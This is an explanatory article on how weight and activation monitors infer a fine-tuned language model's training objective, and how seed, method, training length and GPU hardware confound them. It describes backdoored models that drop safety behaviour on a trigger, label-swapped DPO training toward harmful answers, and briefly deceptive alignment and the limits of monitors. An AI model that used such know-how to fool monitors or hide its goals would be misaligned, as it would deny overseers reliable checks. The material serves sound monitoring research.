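# Separating what a model was trained toward from other differences between training runs

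## What does a monitor have to separate from what?

Weight and activation monitoring is a family of methods for working out what a neural network learned in training by examining the network itself. A monitor uses a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text) to infer the training objective, meaning the behaviour that the training signal rewarded or demonstrated. Weights and activations also carry traces of other features of the training run, called nuisance factors, such as how long it lasted, which algorithm it used and which random numbers it started from. A monitor that detects a nuisance factor can look just like one that detects the objective.

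Suppose an auditor receives two models that started out identical. One developer trained the first toward harmful answers for 2,000 steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Another developer trained the second toward harmless answers for 200 steps. The auditor, who knows none of this, compares the two files and finds that the weights differ. They would have differed even if both developers had trained toward the same kind of answer, because ten times as many steps will usually move the weights further from where they started.

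A real collection of models is similar. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built 38 variants of a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained the badly behaved ones for between 50 and 2,000 steps. The overall size of the weight change almost always grew with the number of steps. But in a pilot with six models and two different bad objectives, a classifier given only this size did worse than chance at telling the objectives apart, so an auditor who relied on it would have measured training time instead of the objective.

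### How fine-tuning changes a model

During pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how the model responds. The model that fine-tuning starts from is called the base model, and it may already have had training beyond pre-training. Paul's base model, for example, had already learned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning usually takes much less computation than pre-training. For GPT-3, Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pre-training and 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning.

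Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example answers and raises the probability that it gives to each of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), works on pairs, with a preferred and a rejected answer to every prompt. Let *a* be the logarithm of the ratio between the preferred answer's probability now and its probability under a frozen reference model, and let *b* be the same quantity for the rejected answer. DPO then minimizes

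−log σ(β(*a* − *b*)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the reference. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. To train toward harm, a developer can simply swap the labels, as Paul did with a public set of preference pairs.

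Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers, with no rejected answer to make less likely. A model that learns a behaviour this way therefore goes through different updates from one that learns it from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A monitor may be able to tell the two models apart even though they were trained toward the same behaviour.

A developer can let fine-tuning change all the weights or train far fewer numbers with a LoRA adapter. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each original weight matrix *W* and added a trainable product *BA* to it, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. The width of *B* is the adapter's rank. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million. *A* starts out random and *B* starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. The random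 values in *A* still affect training. The first update can alter only *B*, so the resulting change to the model responds only to the few input directions in *A*.

Those random numbers come from a seed. The recipe is everything else that specifies the training: the method, the data, the number of steps, and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) with its settings, called hyperparameters. A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed.

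### What a monitor measures

Most weight monitors begin with the weight difference, the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. For a LoRA adapter this is just the product *BA*, up to a constant. The difference is still a large table of numbers, and singular value decomposition (SVD) puts it in order by writing it as a sum:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern *v* in the layer's input and adds one pattern *u* to its output, with strength σ (here a number, not the logistic function). The strongest term comes first. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight terms per matrix. The square root of the sum of the squared strengths is the Frobenius norm, one of the measures of size that varied with the step count in Paul's models.

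In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the strongest output patterns correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning added, such as obeying a secret trigger phrase. The sign of each pattern is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both *u* and *v* leaves the term unchanged. The method in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) therefore ignores sign when it matches these patterns to words.

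To compute an activation difference, an investigator runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the same layer and token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged these differences over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, separately for each of the first five tokens. The averages often indicated the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the text was unrelated to it.

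Many monitors turn these numbers into a verdict with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The usual score for such a classifier is the AUROC (also written AUC), the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A score of 0 means the classifier ranks every positive case below every negative one, which does happen. Paul trained a classifier to tell DPO models from well-behaved ones, then applied it to models whose adapters were constructed directly, without gradient training. Every constructed model received a lower "drift" score than every DPO model.

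Perfect scores are also more likely to occur by chance when there are few test models. With two positive and three negative test cases, a classifier that ranks at random scores 1.00 one time in ten. Paul's hardest comparison had five test models.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows that a successful probe may mean little. Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of models with the same settings and seed, one on wrong but plausible answers and the other on correct answers. The first is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to show a known behaviour. The second is a matched control, trained the same way except that the answers in its training data do not show the behaviour. Probes separated the two models in each pair almost perfectly for all five base models. But a probe also separated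 two models fine-tuned on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The honesty probe's high score alone therefore could not rule out that it detected only a general effect of fine-tuning. It probably detected more than that, because the two probes mostly relied on different directions in the activations.

### Four parts of a measurement

Take any number that a monitor computes from one model, call it *Y*, and write it as

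*Y* = μ + *O* + *N* + *I* + ε.

The baseline μ is the average over all the models in the comparison, and the other terms account for this model's departure from it. *O* is the objective effect, the average departure of models with this objective. *N* is the nuisance effect, the average departure of models with this training length, or this method, whatever their objective. *I* is the interaction, the additional departure that arises because the nuisance factor acts differently under different objectives. ε is run-to-run noise, the variation among runs that differ only in their seeds.

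*Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) uses this equation without the interaction for biological samples. Leaving it out is riskier for trained models. Paul measured how often models complied with harmful requests at six training lengths. Among models trained to prefer harmful answers, compliance rose with the number of steps (rank correlation of 0.986). Among models trained to prefer unhelpful answers, the correlation was 0.37, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points, so there was no single effect of more steps to subtract from both groups.

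For the auditor's two models, the baseline drops out and the observed difference is

*Y*₁ − *Y*₂ = (*O*₁ − *O*₂) + (*N*₁ − *N*₂) + (*I*₁ − *I*₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂).

The auditor wants to know the first bracket but can measure only the total. Retraining each recipe with new seeds and averaging the results would shrink the last bracket, the noise between runs, but not the two in the middle. Feeding more text to the same two models would not reduce even that noise, because the same random variation from a model's training run affects all its activations, so the sample size for a claim about objectives is the number of runs.

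### How the nuisance lines up with the objective

How much harm a nuisance factor does depends on how it is spread over the objectives. Suppose that training is either short or long, that long training adds an amount *L* to the measurement, and that there is no interaction. Let *p* be the share of long runs among the harmful models and *q* the share among the harmless ones. On average, the two groups then differ by

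(*O*₁ − *O*₂) + (*p* − *q*)*L*.

When *p* equals *q*, training length is unrelated to the objective and the second term vanishes. Length still spreads out the values within each group, so the auditor needs more models to detect a real difference, but it does not bias the comparison. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues set out to create this situation in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026). They trained 1,000 adapters for image generators on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult content, and randomly varied the rank, learning rate and number of steps in both groups.

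When *p* and *q* differ, the measured difference between the groups includes part of *L*, so training length is a confound. If 80 per cent of runs in one group are long and 30 per cent in the other, half of *L* is mistaken for an effect of the objective. If *L* has the opposite sign, it can hide a real effect instead. Suriyakumar and colleagues found a similar problem in about a thousand adapters they collected from CivitAI, a public sharing site. The adult adapters had twice the median rank and twice the median learning rate of the others. A classifier that saw only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as one that saw a compressed version of the weights. Rescaling every layer of the test adapters to the same size removed that clue and lowered the weight classifier's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.832, which suggests that the classifier had relied partly, but clearly not entirely,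 on size.

An auditor can in principle correct for a partial imbalance if every objective occurs at every level of the nuisance factor (overlap). When the nuisance factor is run length, for example, the auditor can compare long runs with long runs and short runs with short runs.

If all the harmful models had long training and all the harmless ones had short training, *p* − *q* is 1 and the groups differ by the objective effect plus all of *L*. No harmful model can be compared with a harmless one of the same training length, and adding more models of the same kind only measures the sum more precisely. The auditor's two models have this problem, and so does one of Paul's main comparisons, in which the "healthy" models all came from SFT and the "drifted" ones all came from DPO or direct construction. The classifier separated them perfectly, but it could have done so by detecting SFT. Paul's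 comparison between two DPO objectives is better evidence because those models share their method and hyperparameters.

Geneticists met the same problem when they began to measure thousands of genes at once. A batch is a set of samples that a laboratory processes together, and *Thinking points for effective batch correction on biomedical data* defines batch effects as systematic differences with causes other than the condition under study, such as a change of machine or staff. A trained model corresponds to a sample, a weight or activation feature to a gene, a recipe to a batch, and a training objective to a biological group. The same equation applies. According to *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, layouts with one treatment per batch are extreme but not uncommon. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a comparison of two ethnic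 groups in which most of the European data were two years older than the Asian data. More than 4,000 genes seemed to differ in activity, but a reanalysis attributed this mainly to the year of measurement. High accuracy doesn't rule out confounding. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* mentions clinical studies whose classifiers did very well on perfectly confounded data, which researchers later abandoned as useless. Biologists responded with batch correction, a group of statistical adjustments meant to remove differences between batches and keep those between groups. The analogy is imperfect because a recipe includes the training data, and the objective also comes from that data.

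### Three readings of "trained toward"

To use the equation, someone must first define the objective. The easiest interpretation is the objective in the training recipe, which anyone with the training records can look up. For example, the records might show pairs that reward harmful answers or examples that demonstrate harmless ones.

A second reading is the behaviour the model actually learned, which takes testing to establish and may fall short of the recipe or go beyond it. Paul built adapters to weaken a model's refusals, but the models produced incoherent repetition instead. One automatic judge marked nearly all of it as unsafe, while a stronger judge found no harmful answer among 300. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes models whose behaviour went beyond the recipe. Those trained on risky financial advice became misaligned in general,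 and one trained on lists of numbers developed a fondness for cats. A monitor that reported "finance" or "numbers" would identify the recipe correctly but miss the behaviour that mattered.

"Trained toward" can also refer to a goal that the model may hold and would pursue in situations unlike its training. The worry is deceptive alignment, a theoretical scenario in which a system appears aligned in training and tests while pursuing an objective other than its training objective. Good behaviour in tests is compatible with more than one goal, so neither the records nor the tests can show which one a model holds. Zolfaghari states explicitly that the wrong-answer models learned to produce wrong answers, and does not claim that they know the right ones and hold them back.

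Researchers have tested these monitors on training recipes and behaviours. Zolfaghari and Suriyakumar and colleagues scored theirs against what the training data contained, and Paul added a measure of harmful compliance. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for trigger phrases and for topics that a model had been made to forget. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents an adapter that describes weight differences in words and was tested on hidden behaviours and newly learned facts. None of these tests scores a monitor against a goal, so a conclusion about a model's goals would need a further argument.

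## How much do seed, optimizer, training length and hardware change a trained model?

The first large measurement of how training choices affect a trained model used small image classifiers. In *Classifying the Classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 networks and saved the weights of each at 20 points during training. For each network, they randomly chose one of five image datasets, one of three optimizers, one of four activation functions (the nonlinear step between layers) and one of four schemes for setting the initial weights. They also varied the learning rate (which scales each update), the batch size (the number of examples per update) and whether to distort the training images. For 13,000 of the networks, they chose the architecture at random too.

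They then trained "meta-classifiers", which take a network's weights as input and predict one of these choices. On networks with the same architecture and 92,868 weights each, the best meta-classifier identified the dataset, optimizer, activation function, initialization scheme and use of distortion with what the paper calls "fairly high accuracy". It did badly only on batch size. The paper shows the accuracies in a bar chart without numbers, but guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time for dataset, 33 for optimizer and 25 for initialization. A linear classifier given only summary statistics for each layer was nearly as accurate for dataset, optimizer and activation function.

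A meta-classifier given only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in the network recovered initialization most easily, followed by activation function and optimizer. All three were generally easier to recover than the dataset, which is the closest thing to a training objective in this experiment. So a monitor that looks for whatever most easily separates two groups of networks may well detect a difference in optimizer before a difference in training objective.

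Drawing the training choices at random should have kept them unrelated to one another, but filtering the networks afterwards probably introduced some correlations. According to the supplement to *Classifying the classifier* (2020), the meta-classifiers used only networks that had learned something, which were 2,638 of the 3,000 with a shared architecture. Networks failed more often on some datasets and with some combinations of initialization and activation function, so the remaining networks were no longer an even mixture.

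A model's weights hold a lot of information about its training data. *MLDS* (2021) describes collections with 1,000 small networks for each data source. A neural-network classifier identified the right source out of five at least 99 per cent of the time, and the right one out of a hundred 46 per cent of the time. But these networks all started from random weights, and fine-tuned models can differ much less because they start from the same base model.

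### How small differences grow

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. Whether they varied the initial weights, the order of the data, the image distortions or only the tiny calculation differences in the GPU software, two finished models disagreed on between 10.5 and 10.7 per cent of test images. Changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced roughly as much variation. In one such pair, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data and by more than 10 after the third. Both models finished at about 90 per cent accuracy but made different mistakes.

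For networks like these, changing the recipe is enough to make two runs diverge, so using the same seed for both does not remove the noise between them.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when this sensitivity ends. They trained an image classifier up to some point, copied it, altered the copy once and trained both identically afterwards. They then blended the two final sets of weights in varying proportions and recorded how far the training error rose above that of the two models. A large rise, called a barrier, means that the models have settled on different solutions. Altering a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training, and halfway through, producing a barrier required a change about a tenth the size of the initial weights.

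Summers and Dinneen saw a slower decline. Their models varied almost as much when the randomness began after 50 of the 500 passes through the data as when it began at the start. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on for the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network once.

Fine-tuning begins long after the sensitive phase, and Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were usually far more stable. But on two of the tasks they tried with BERT, an older language model that reads text but does not generate it, the version with the most pre-training produced the largest barriers. In image classifiers trained from scratch, the Adam optimizer made runs diverge more, while larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made them diverge less. The recipe therefore affects the size of the run-to-run noise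 ε as well as the average result, so an auditor can't safely assume that two recipes are equally noisy.

Differences between runs also affect the text a language model writes. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models with a billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, then used a classifier to identify which of three models had written a given passage. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 46 per cent of the time when the models differed only in seed, 49 per cent when they differed in learning rate and 43 per cent when they differed in weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero).

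The experiment trained only one model at each learning rate, and any change of setting can produce a different model, so most of the 49 per cent may be ordinary variation between runs. The result therefore doesn't establish that learning rate has a slightly stronger effect than seed. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies told the three seeds apart better than the three learning rates. Measuring the effect of learning rate itself would have required several seeds at each rate.

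Fine-tuning one model three times on the same examples in different orders also left a trace, which the classifier detected 40 per cent of the time. These accuracies are for single passages, so an investigator with many passages from a model would probably do better.

The models became harder to tell apart in longer training runs, up to a trillion tokens. However, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's random initial weights give it preferences for particular tokens, and that these preferences remain detectable throughout training. The paper's method averages a model's outputs over many inputs, which could reveal a bias too faint to show in a single passage.

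### Some measurements are noisier than others

How much a new seed matters depends on what is measured. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) scored how fine-tuning shifts a model's internal bias across social groups. Three runs with different seeds on one dataset averaged 0.270, with a standard deviation of 0.013, and three on another averaged −0.112, with a standard deviation of 0.024. The gap of 0.38 between the datasets is far larger than the variation between seeds.

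In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three models trained to reason in Greek with the same recipe but different seeds had accuracies up to 7.7 percentage points apart. All three reasoned entirely in Greek, and the length of their reasoning hardly differed, but the share of replies without the required answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. A monitor therefore needs a separate estimate of seed noise for each quantity it uses.

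### A distance between models

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) made such an estimate for activations in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They asked whether fine-tuning moves a model further from its base than two runs of the same fine-tuning are from each other. They mainly studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, which they trained to call software functions.

To compare models, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a small number of active "features" chosen from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 32,768 features, with 50 active at a time. Its makers had trained it on the base model alone, and Chen and colleagues applied it unchanged to every model, so feature number 500, say, was always the same feature. They built a co-activation graph for each model as follows:

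1. Run the model on 500 passages of general text and record the activations at the last token, in layers 14 and 22.
2. Convert each set of activations into 50 active features, each with a strength.
3. For each passage, multiply the strength of every active feature in layer 14 by the strength of every active feature in layer 22. This gives up to 2,500 products, of which the 2,000 largest count.
4. Average the product for each pair of features over the 500 passages, using zero where the pair did not count.
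5. Keep the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages. These are the edges of the graph.

An edge means that two features tend to be active on the same passages. It does not show that one causes the other.

If *E* and *E*′ are the edge sets of two models, the edge-Jaccard distance between them is

*D* = 1 − |*E* ∩ *E*′| / |*E* ∪ *E*′|,

or one minus the number of shared edges divided by the number found in either graph. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 edges differ. The graphs then share 9,800 edges and contain 10,200 between them, so *D* is about 0.039. Identical graphs have a distance of 0, and graphs with no edge in common have a distance of 1.

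### Measuring against reruns

Chen and colleagues ran each recipe several times with different seeds and computed the distance between every pair of runs. The range of these distances is the recipe's band. They then measured each run's distance from the base model and counted the run as outside the band if that distance was larger than every distance between reruns.

They did this for SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The SFT and DPO runs trained LoRA adapters, while the GRPO runs changed all the weights. They repeated the SFT test on a second, larger model, Llama-3.1-8B.

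| Recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

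(The fifth SFT run in the first row is an earlier one that did not help to form the band.)

SFT clearly changed the graph, replacing around 300 of the 10,000 edges, but two SFT runs also differed from each other by 175 to 194 edges. That is more than half the difference between the base and an SFT model, so an investigator who compared the base with a single SFT model would attribute to SFT many changes that a second run would not reproduce.

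DPO is at the edge of its band. Its average distance from the base barely changed with training length, from 0.0327 at 12 steps to 0.0342 at 60, whereas the size of the weight change usually grew with the number of steps in Paul's models.

The GRPO runs were no further from the base model than from one another, yet GRPO raised accuracy on 100 new function-calling problems from 53 per cent to about 89. SFT reached 64 per cent, too small a gain to distinguish from chance with so few problems. A monitor that used this graph on general text would therefore have missed the training that most clearly improved the model. The change might be visible on function-calling text, but the measurement there was too noisy to detect even SFT. The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, which probably increased the spread among them and made a change harder to detect.

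The range of distances between reruns needs to be measured separately for each training recipe. When Chen and colleagues used SFT to train all the weights instead of an adapter, the reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart and 0.308 to 0.319 from the base. The adapter runs were only about 0.06 from the base, so they would have looked like noise if judged by the range for full-weight training.

On general text, the SFT runs were also outside their band under four other distance measures, two of which did not use the autoencoder. For DPO, the number of 29-step runs outside their band ranged from zero to three out of four, depending on the measure.

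### What a few reruns can prove

The original SFT run's distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. If such distances followed a normal distribution, a deviation that large would practically never occur by chance. But four runs are too few to establish the distribution's shape, and the six distances between them are not independent, because each run contributes to three of them.

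Chen and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, *k* reruns can give no better than

*p* ≤ 1/(*k* + 1),

however far the base is from the runs. Here *p* is the probability that all *k* runs would fall outside the band if training had made no difference beyond the usual variation.

The proof treats the base as one more run, which gives *k* + 1 models. A model is the odd one out if its distance to every other model is greater than any distance among the others. At most one model can be the odd one out, because if A and B both were, then for any third model C, A would be further from C than B is and B would be further from C than A is, which is impossible. If nothing distinguishes the base from the runs, each of the *k* + 1 models is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the base's chance is at most 1/(*k* + 1).

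With *k* = 4, the bound is 1/5, or 0.2. Making the SFT effect ten times larger would not lower it, nor would counting the six distances between runs as six runs. With *k* = 19, the bound reaches 1/20, the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but only if all 19 runs fall outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs. The band widened to 0.0298–0.0390, as a range tends to do with more data, but all 20 runs fell outside it, at 0.0571 to 0.0635 from the base. That gives *p* ≤ 1/21, just under 0.05. An auditor who has only one model and cannot rerun its recipe cannot compute a band.

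Counting the base as one more run assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the labels on the models would not change the probability of any outcome. This is strictly false here, because every run started from the base, and Chen and colleagues present it as a modelling choice.

The base's special position matters most for results inside the band. In ordinary geometry, runs that moved equally far from the base in unrelated directions would be about 1.4 times as far from one another as from the base. The DPO and GRPO runs were only about as far from one another as from the base, which is weak evidence that they share some change. The evidence is weak because edge-Jaccard distance does not follow ordinary geometry. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a result inside the band as a failure to detect a change, since such a result does not rule out a change that all the runs share.

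Comparing two recipes directly avoids the problem of the base and needs fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base than all four DPO runs. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate them this completely, so the probability of such a separation under exchangeability is at most 2/70, or about 0.03. This shows that the recipes have different effects, but it doesn't show that their objectives caused the difference, because the SFT recipe also had a learning rate ten times as high, different training examples and a different dropout setting (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training).

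### The same model on a different GPU

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues reported a pattern in DPO that has since disappeared. The number of runs outside the band rose from none of four at 12 steps to two at 29 and all four at 60, so they concluded that the effect grew with training.

After submitting the paper, Chen and colleagues found that they could not reproduce their graph of the base model. They had built the original on an L40S GPU. When they rebuilt it on a newer H200 with the same model, text, autoencoder and code, the two graphs were 0.0367 apart, about as far as two SFT runs with different seeds. They then rebuilt four old graphs on the types of GPU that had produced them, and each matched the original exactly. On the H200, the same four graphs were 0.03 to 0.037 away from the originals. The likely cause is that GPUs with different architectures round low-precision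 arithmetic differently, which changes the order of feature pairs near the cut-off at 10,000.

This is a batch effect, because the measuring equipment changed the result. It was also completely confounded with the comparison between base and DPO at 29 and 60 steps, since the base graph came from an L40S and every DPO graph from an H100. More DPO runs on the H100 would not have separated the effect of DPO from the effect of the hardware.

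Chen and colleagues rebuilt the graphs so that every comparison used the same GPU architecture. The counts changed from 0, 2 and 4 to 3, 1 and 3, and the researchers withdrew their claim that the effect grew with training. The distances had changed only slightly. At 60 steps, for example, the smallest distance from the base fell from 0.0340 to 0.0317, which moved that run inside the band, whose top was 0.0329. SFT's distances fell by a similar amount but stayed well outside its band.

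Rebuilding a graph requires the model's weights, and Chen and colleagues had deleted one of their six GRPO models, so they could rebuild graphs for only five. One GRPO run was just outside the band in the original graphs, but none of the five was outside it in the rebuilt ones.

Hardware can also affect a model during training, and repeating the measurement on another machine does not remove the effect. Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model twice on the same machine, with the same seed and identical batches. The two runs agreed exactly for five steps and then diverged, probably because the GPU does not always add numbers in the same order.

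## Can monitors tell training objectives apart, and what did the tests hold fixed?

Paul built the 38 adapters described earlier to find out whether one can tell from weights alone which objective a developer trained toward. Ten "healthy" adapters came from SFT on the preferred answers in a public set of human preferences. Eight came from DPO toward harmful answers and six from DPO toward unhelpful ones, both with swapped preference labels. Paul made another ten without gradient training, using a technique based on activation steering. He computed a direction in the model's activations associated with fewer refusals (six adapters) or more sycophancy (four) and wrote it into the adapter's matrices. The last four were DPO adapters from a pilot.

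Every adapter had rank 8 and changed two matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. The query matrix helps to determine which earlier tokens a layer draws on, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. Paul decomposed each weight difference into its singular terms and computed three kinds of features:

- Magnitude features measure the size of the change, such as the Frobenius norm and the individual strengths σ.
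- Shape features measure how evenly the strength is spread over the terms. One of them, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest squared strength. It is 1 if a single term does all the work and 8 if eight terms are equally strong.
- Direction features are the cosines between the adapter's strongest output patterns *u* and those of an average healthy adapter.

Paul added the direction features after the pilot, and they became the most important features in the final classifier, with an average coefficient ten times that of the shape features and 30 times that of the magnitude features. They may contain avoidable noise, because Paul's formula depends on the sign of each pattern, which is arbitrary.

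The logistic regression classifier was trained on about 70 per cent of the adapters and tested on the rest. It separated healthy from drifted adapters with an AUROC of 1.00, and scored the same on each of the six pairings among healthy, harmful, unhelpful and refusal-steering adapters. The hardest pairing was the two DPO objectives.

Paul also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the full weight differences of the DPO adapters. The first component separated the two objectives perfectly and was almost uncorrelated with the number of training steps (−0.056). The second was correlated with the number of steps (0.589) but hardly separated the objectives (AUROC 0.55). Paul had expected the first component to reflect training length, but concluded that the adapters vary most by objective.

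### What else differed between Paul's adapters

The healthy and DPO adapters differed in seed as well as method. The healthy adapters had various seeds, while all the main DPO adapters had seed 42. The seed normally sets an adapter's starting matrix *A*, so these DPO adapters probably all started from the same one. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups by objective, by method or by traces of that shared starting matrix.

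This problem also affects the link Paul reports between weights and behaviour. Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the rate of harmful compliance. But healthy adapters scored about 0.001 and DPO adapters about 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. The models trained to be unhelpful also scored high, although they complied with only 15 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 11 per cent for healthy models and 27 per cent for those trained toward harm.

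The comparison between the two DPO objectives avoids the differences in method and seed, but it lacks replication. Each objective had one seed and one set of 200 training examples, and its adapters differed mainly in how long they trained. At eight examples per step, a 50-step run goes through the data twice and a 2,000-step run 80 times. Runs that share their data and seed but stop at different points are more like snapshots of one run than independent runs. The test is therefore close to a comparison of one run per objective, and it can't separate the effect of the objective from run-to-run noise.

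The principal components don't solve this, because any two diverging training paths could produce the same pattern. Suppose the two paths run straight from the base model in perpendicular directions *u* and *w*, and models stop at the same set of distances *t* along both. The models' positions along *u* − *w* are *t*/√2 on one path and −*t*/√2 on the other, so the variance in that direction is half the average of *t*². Their positions along *u* + *w* are *t*/√2 on both paths, so the variance in that direction is half the variance of *t*. The first variance is larger unless the average distance is zero, so the first component separates the paths and the second measures how far each model has travelled.

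This argument would also apply to two runs with the same objective but different seeds, if their paths diverged. It is a simplified model, because real training paths are not straight lines and Paul's first component explained only 20.6 per cent of the variance. Training each objective with several seeds would show whether the first component groups models by objective or by run.

The two objectives also came with different prompts, since one set of preference pairs was about harmlessness and the other about helpfulness. This difference may or may not count as part of the objective, but Paul could have removed it by also training on each set with its preferences unreversed.

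Small test sets add more uncertainty. The five test adapters for the two DPO objectives, presumably three of one kind and two of the other, give only six pairs to rank, so the AUROC can move only in steps of one sixth (or one twelfth if there are ties). The classifier scored 0.50 using only the query matrices and 0.83 using only the value matrices. Paul interprets this to mean that query matrices show that something changed and value matrices show what. But the scores differ by only two of the six pairs, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 0.25 to 1, respectively. The intervals for the perfect scores run from 1.00 to 1.00, but only because resampling a perfectly separated test set always gives another perfectly separated one.

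Paul also gives inconsistent numbers of adapters for the component analysis, 14 in the methods and 18 in the results. The reported p-values fit 18, which would be the 14 main DPO adapters plus the four from the pilot. If so, models from an earlier experiment helped determine the components.

A classifier trained on activations distinguished the two objectives with perfect accuracy at every layer, and the directions it used had little in common with those in the weights. Paul regards this as independent confirmation, and it does make an error in one of the analyses less likely. But both analyses used the same models, so any confound in the training would affect them equally.

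Only the steering adapters tested a classifier on a training method it had not seen, and they gave the AUROC of 0.00 reported earlier. Paul's explanation is that DPO builds up changes in many singular directions while steering changes essentially one, so the classifier had learned what gradient training looks like. An AUROC of 0.00 against the DPO adapters does not by itself show whether the steering adapters also scored below the healthy ones. Because the steered models could not produce coherent text, the result may reflect a failed construction more than a difference in training method.

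### Comparing prompts within one model

A monitor can avoid differences between training runs by examining only one model. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, looks for prompts that activate something fine-tuning added. For each layer, it takes the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two matrices, giving 40 directions. As the model processes ordinary text, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine between the model's activations and each direction. It flags a new input if any token's cosine with any direction falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include that value.

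The rate of false alarms falls as the monitor sees more text. If *n* ordinary inputs are interchangeable, the chance that the latest one has the highest value so far on a given direction is 1/*n*, and the same is true of the lowest. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2*t*/*n*.

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs.

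Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which drop their safety behaviour when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged between 93 and 100 per cent of triggered conversations and fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67 per cent of triggered conversations, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary text. On three models made to forget a subject, it flagged 36, 91 and 95 per cent of conversations about that subject.

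Seed, optimizer, training length and method can't explain these differences, because the triggered and ordinary prompts were run through the same weights. The wording of the trigger might explain some of them, since an odd string could produce unusual activations in any model. Running the same triggered prompts through models fine-tuned without the trigger would measure this effect, but the main experiments did not include such models. In a case study of one model, a single direction separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether the request was harmful or harmless, so the direction was not just detecting harmful requests.

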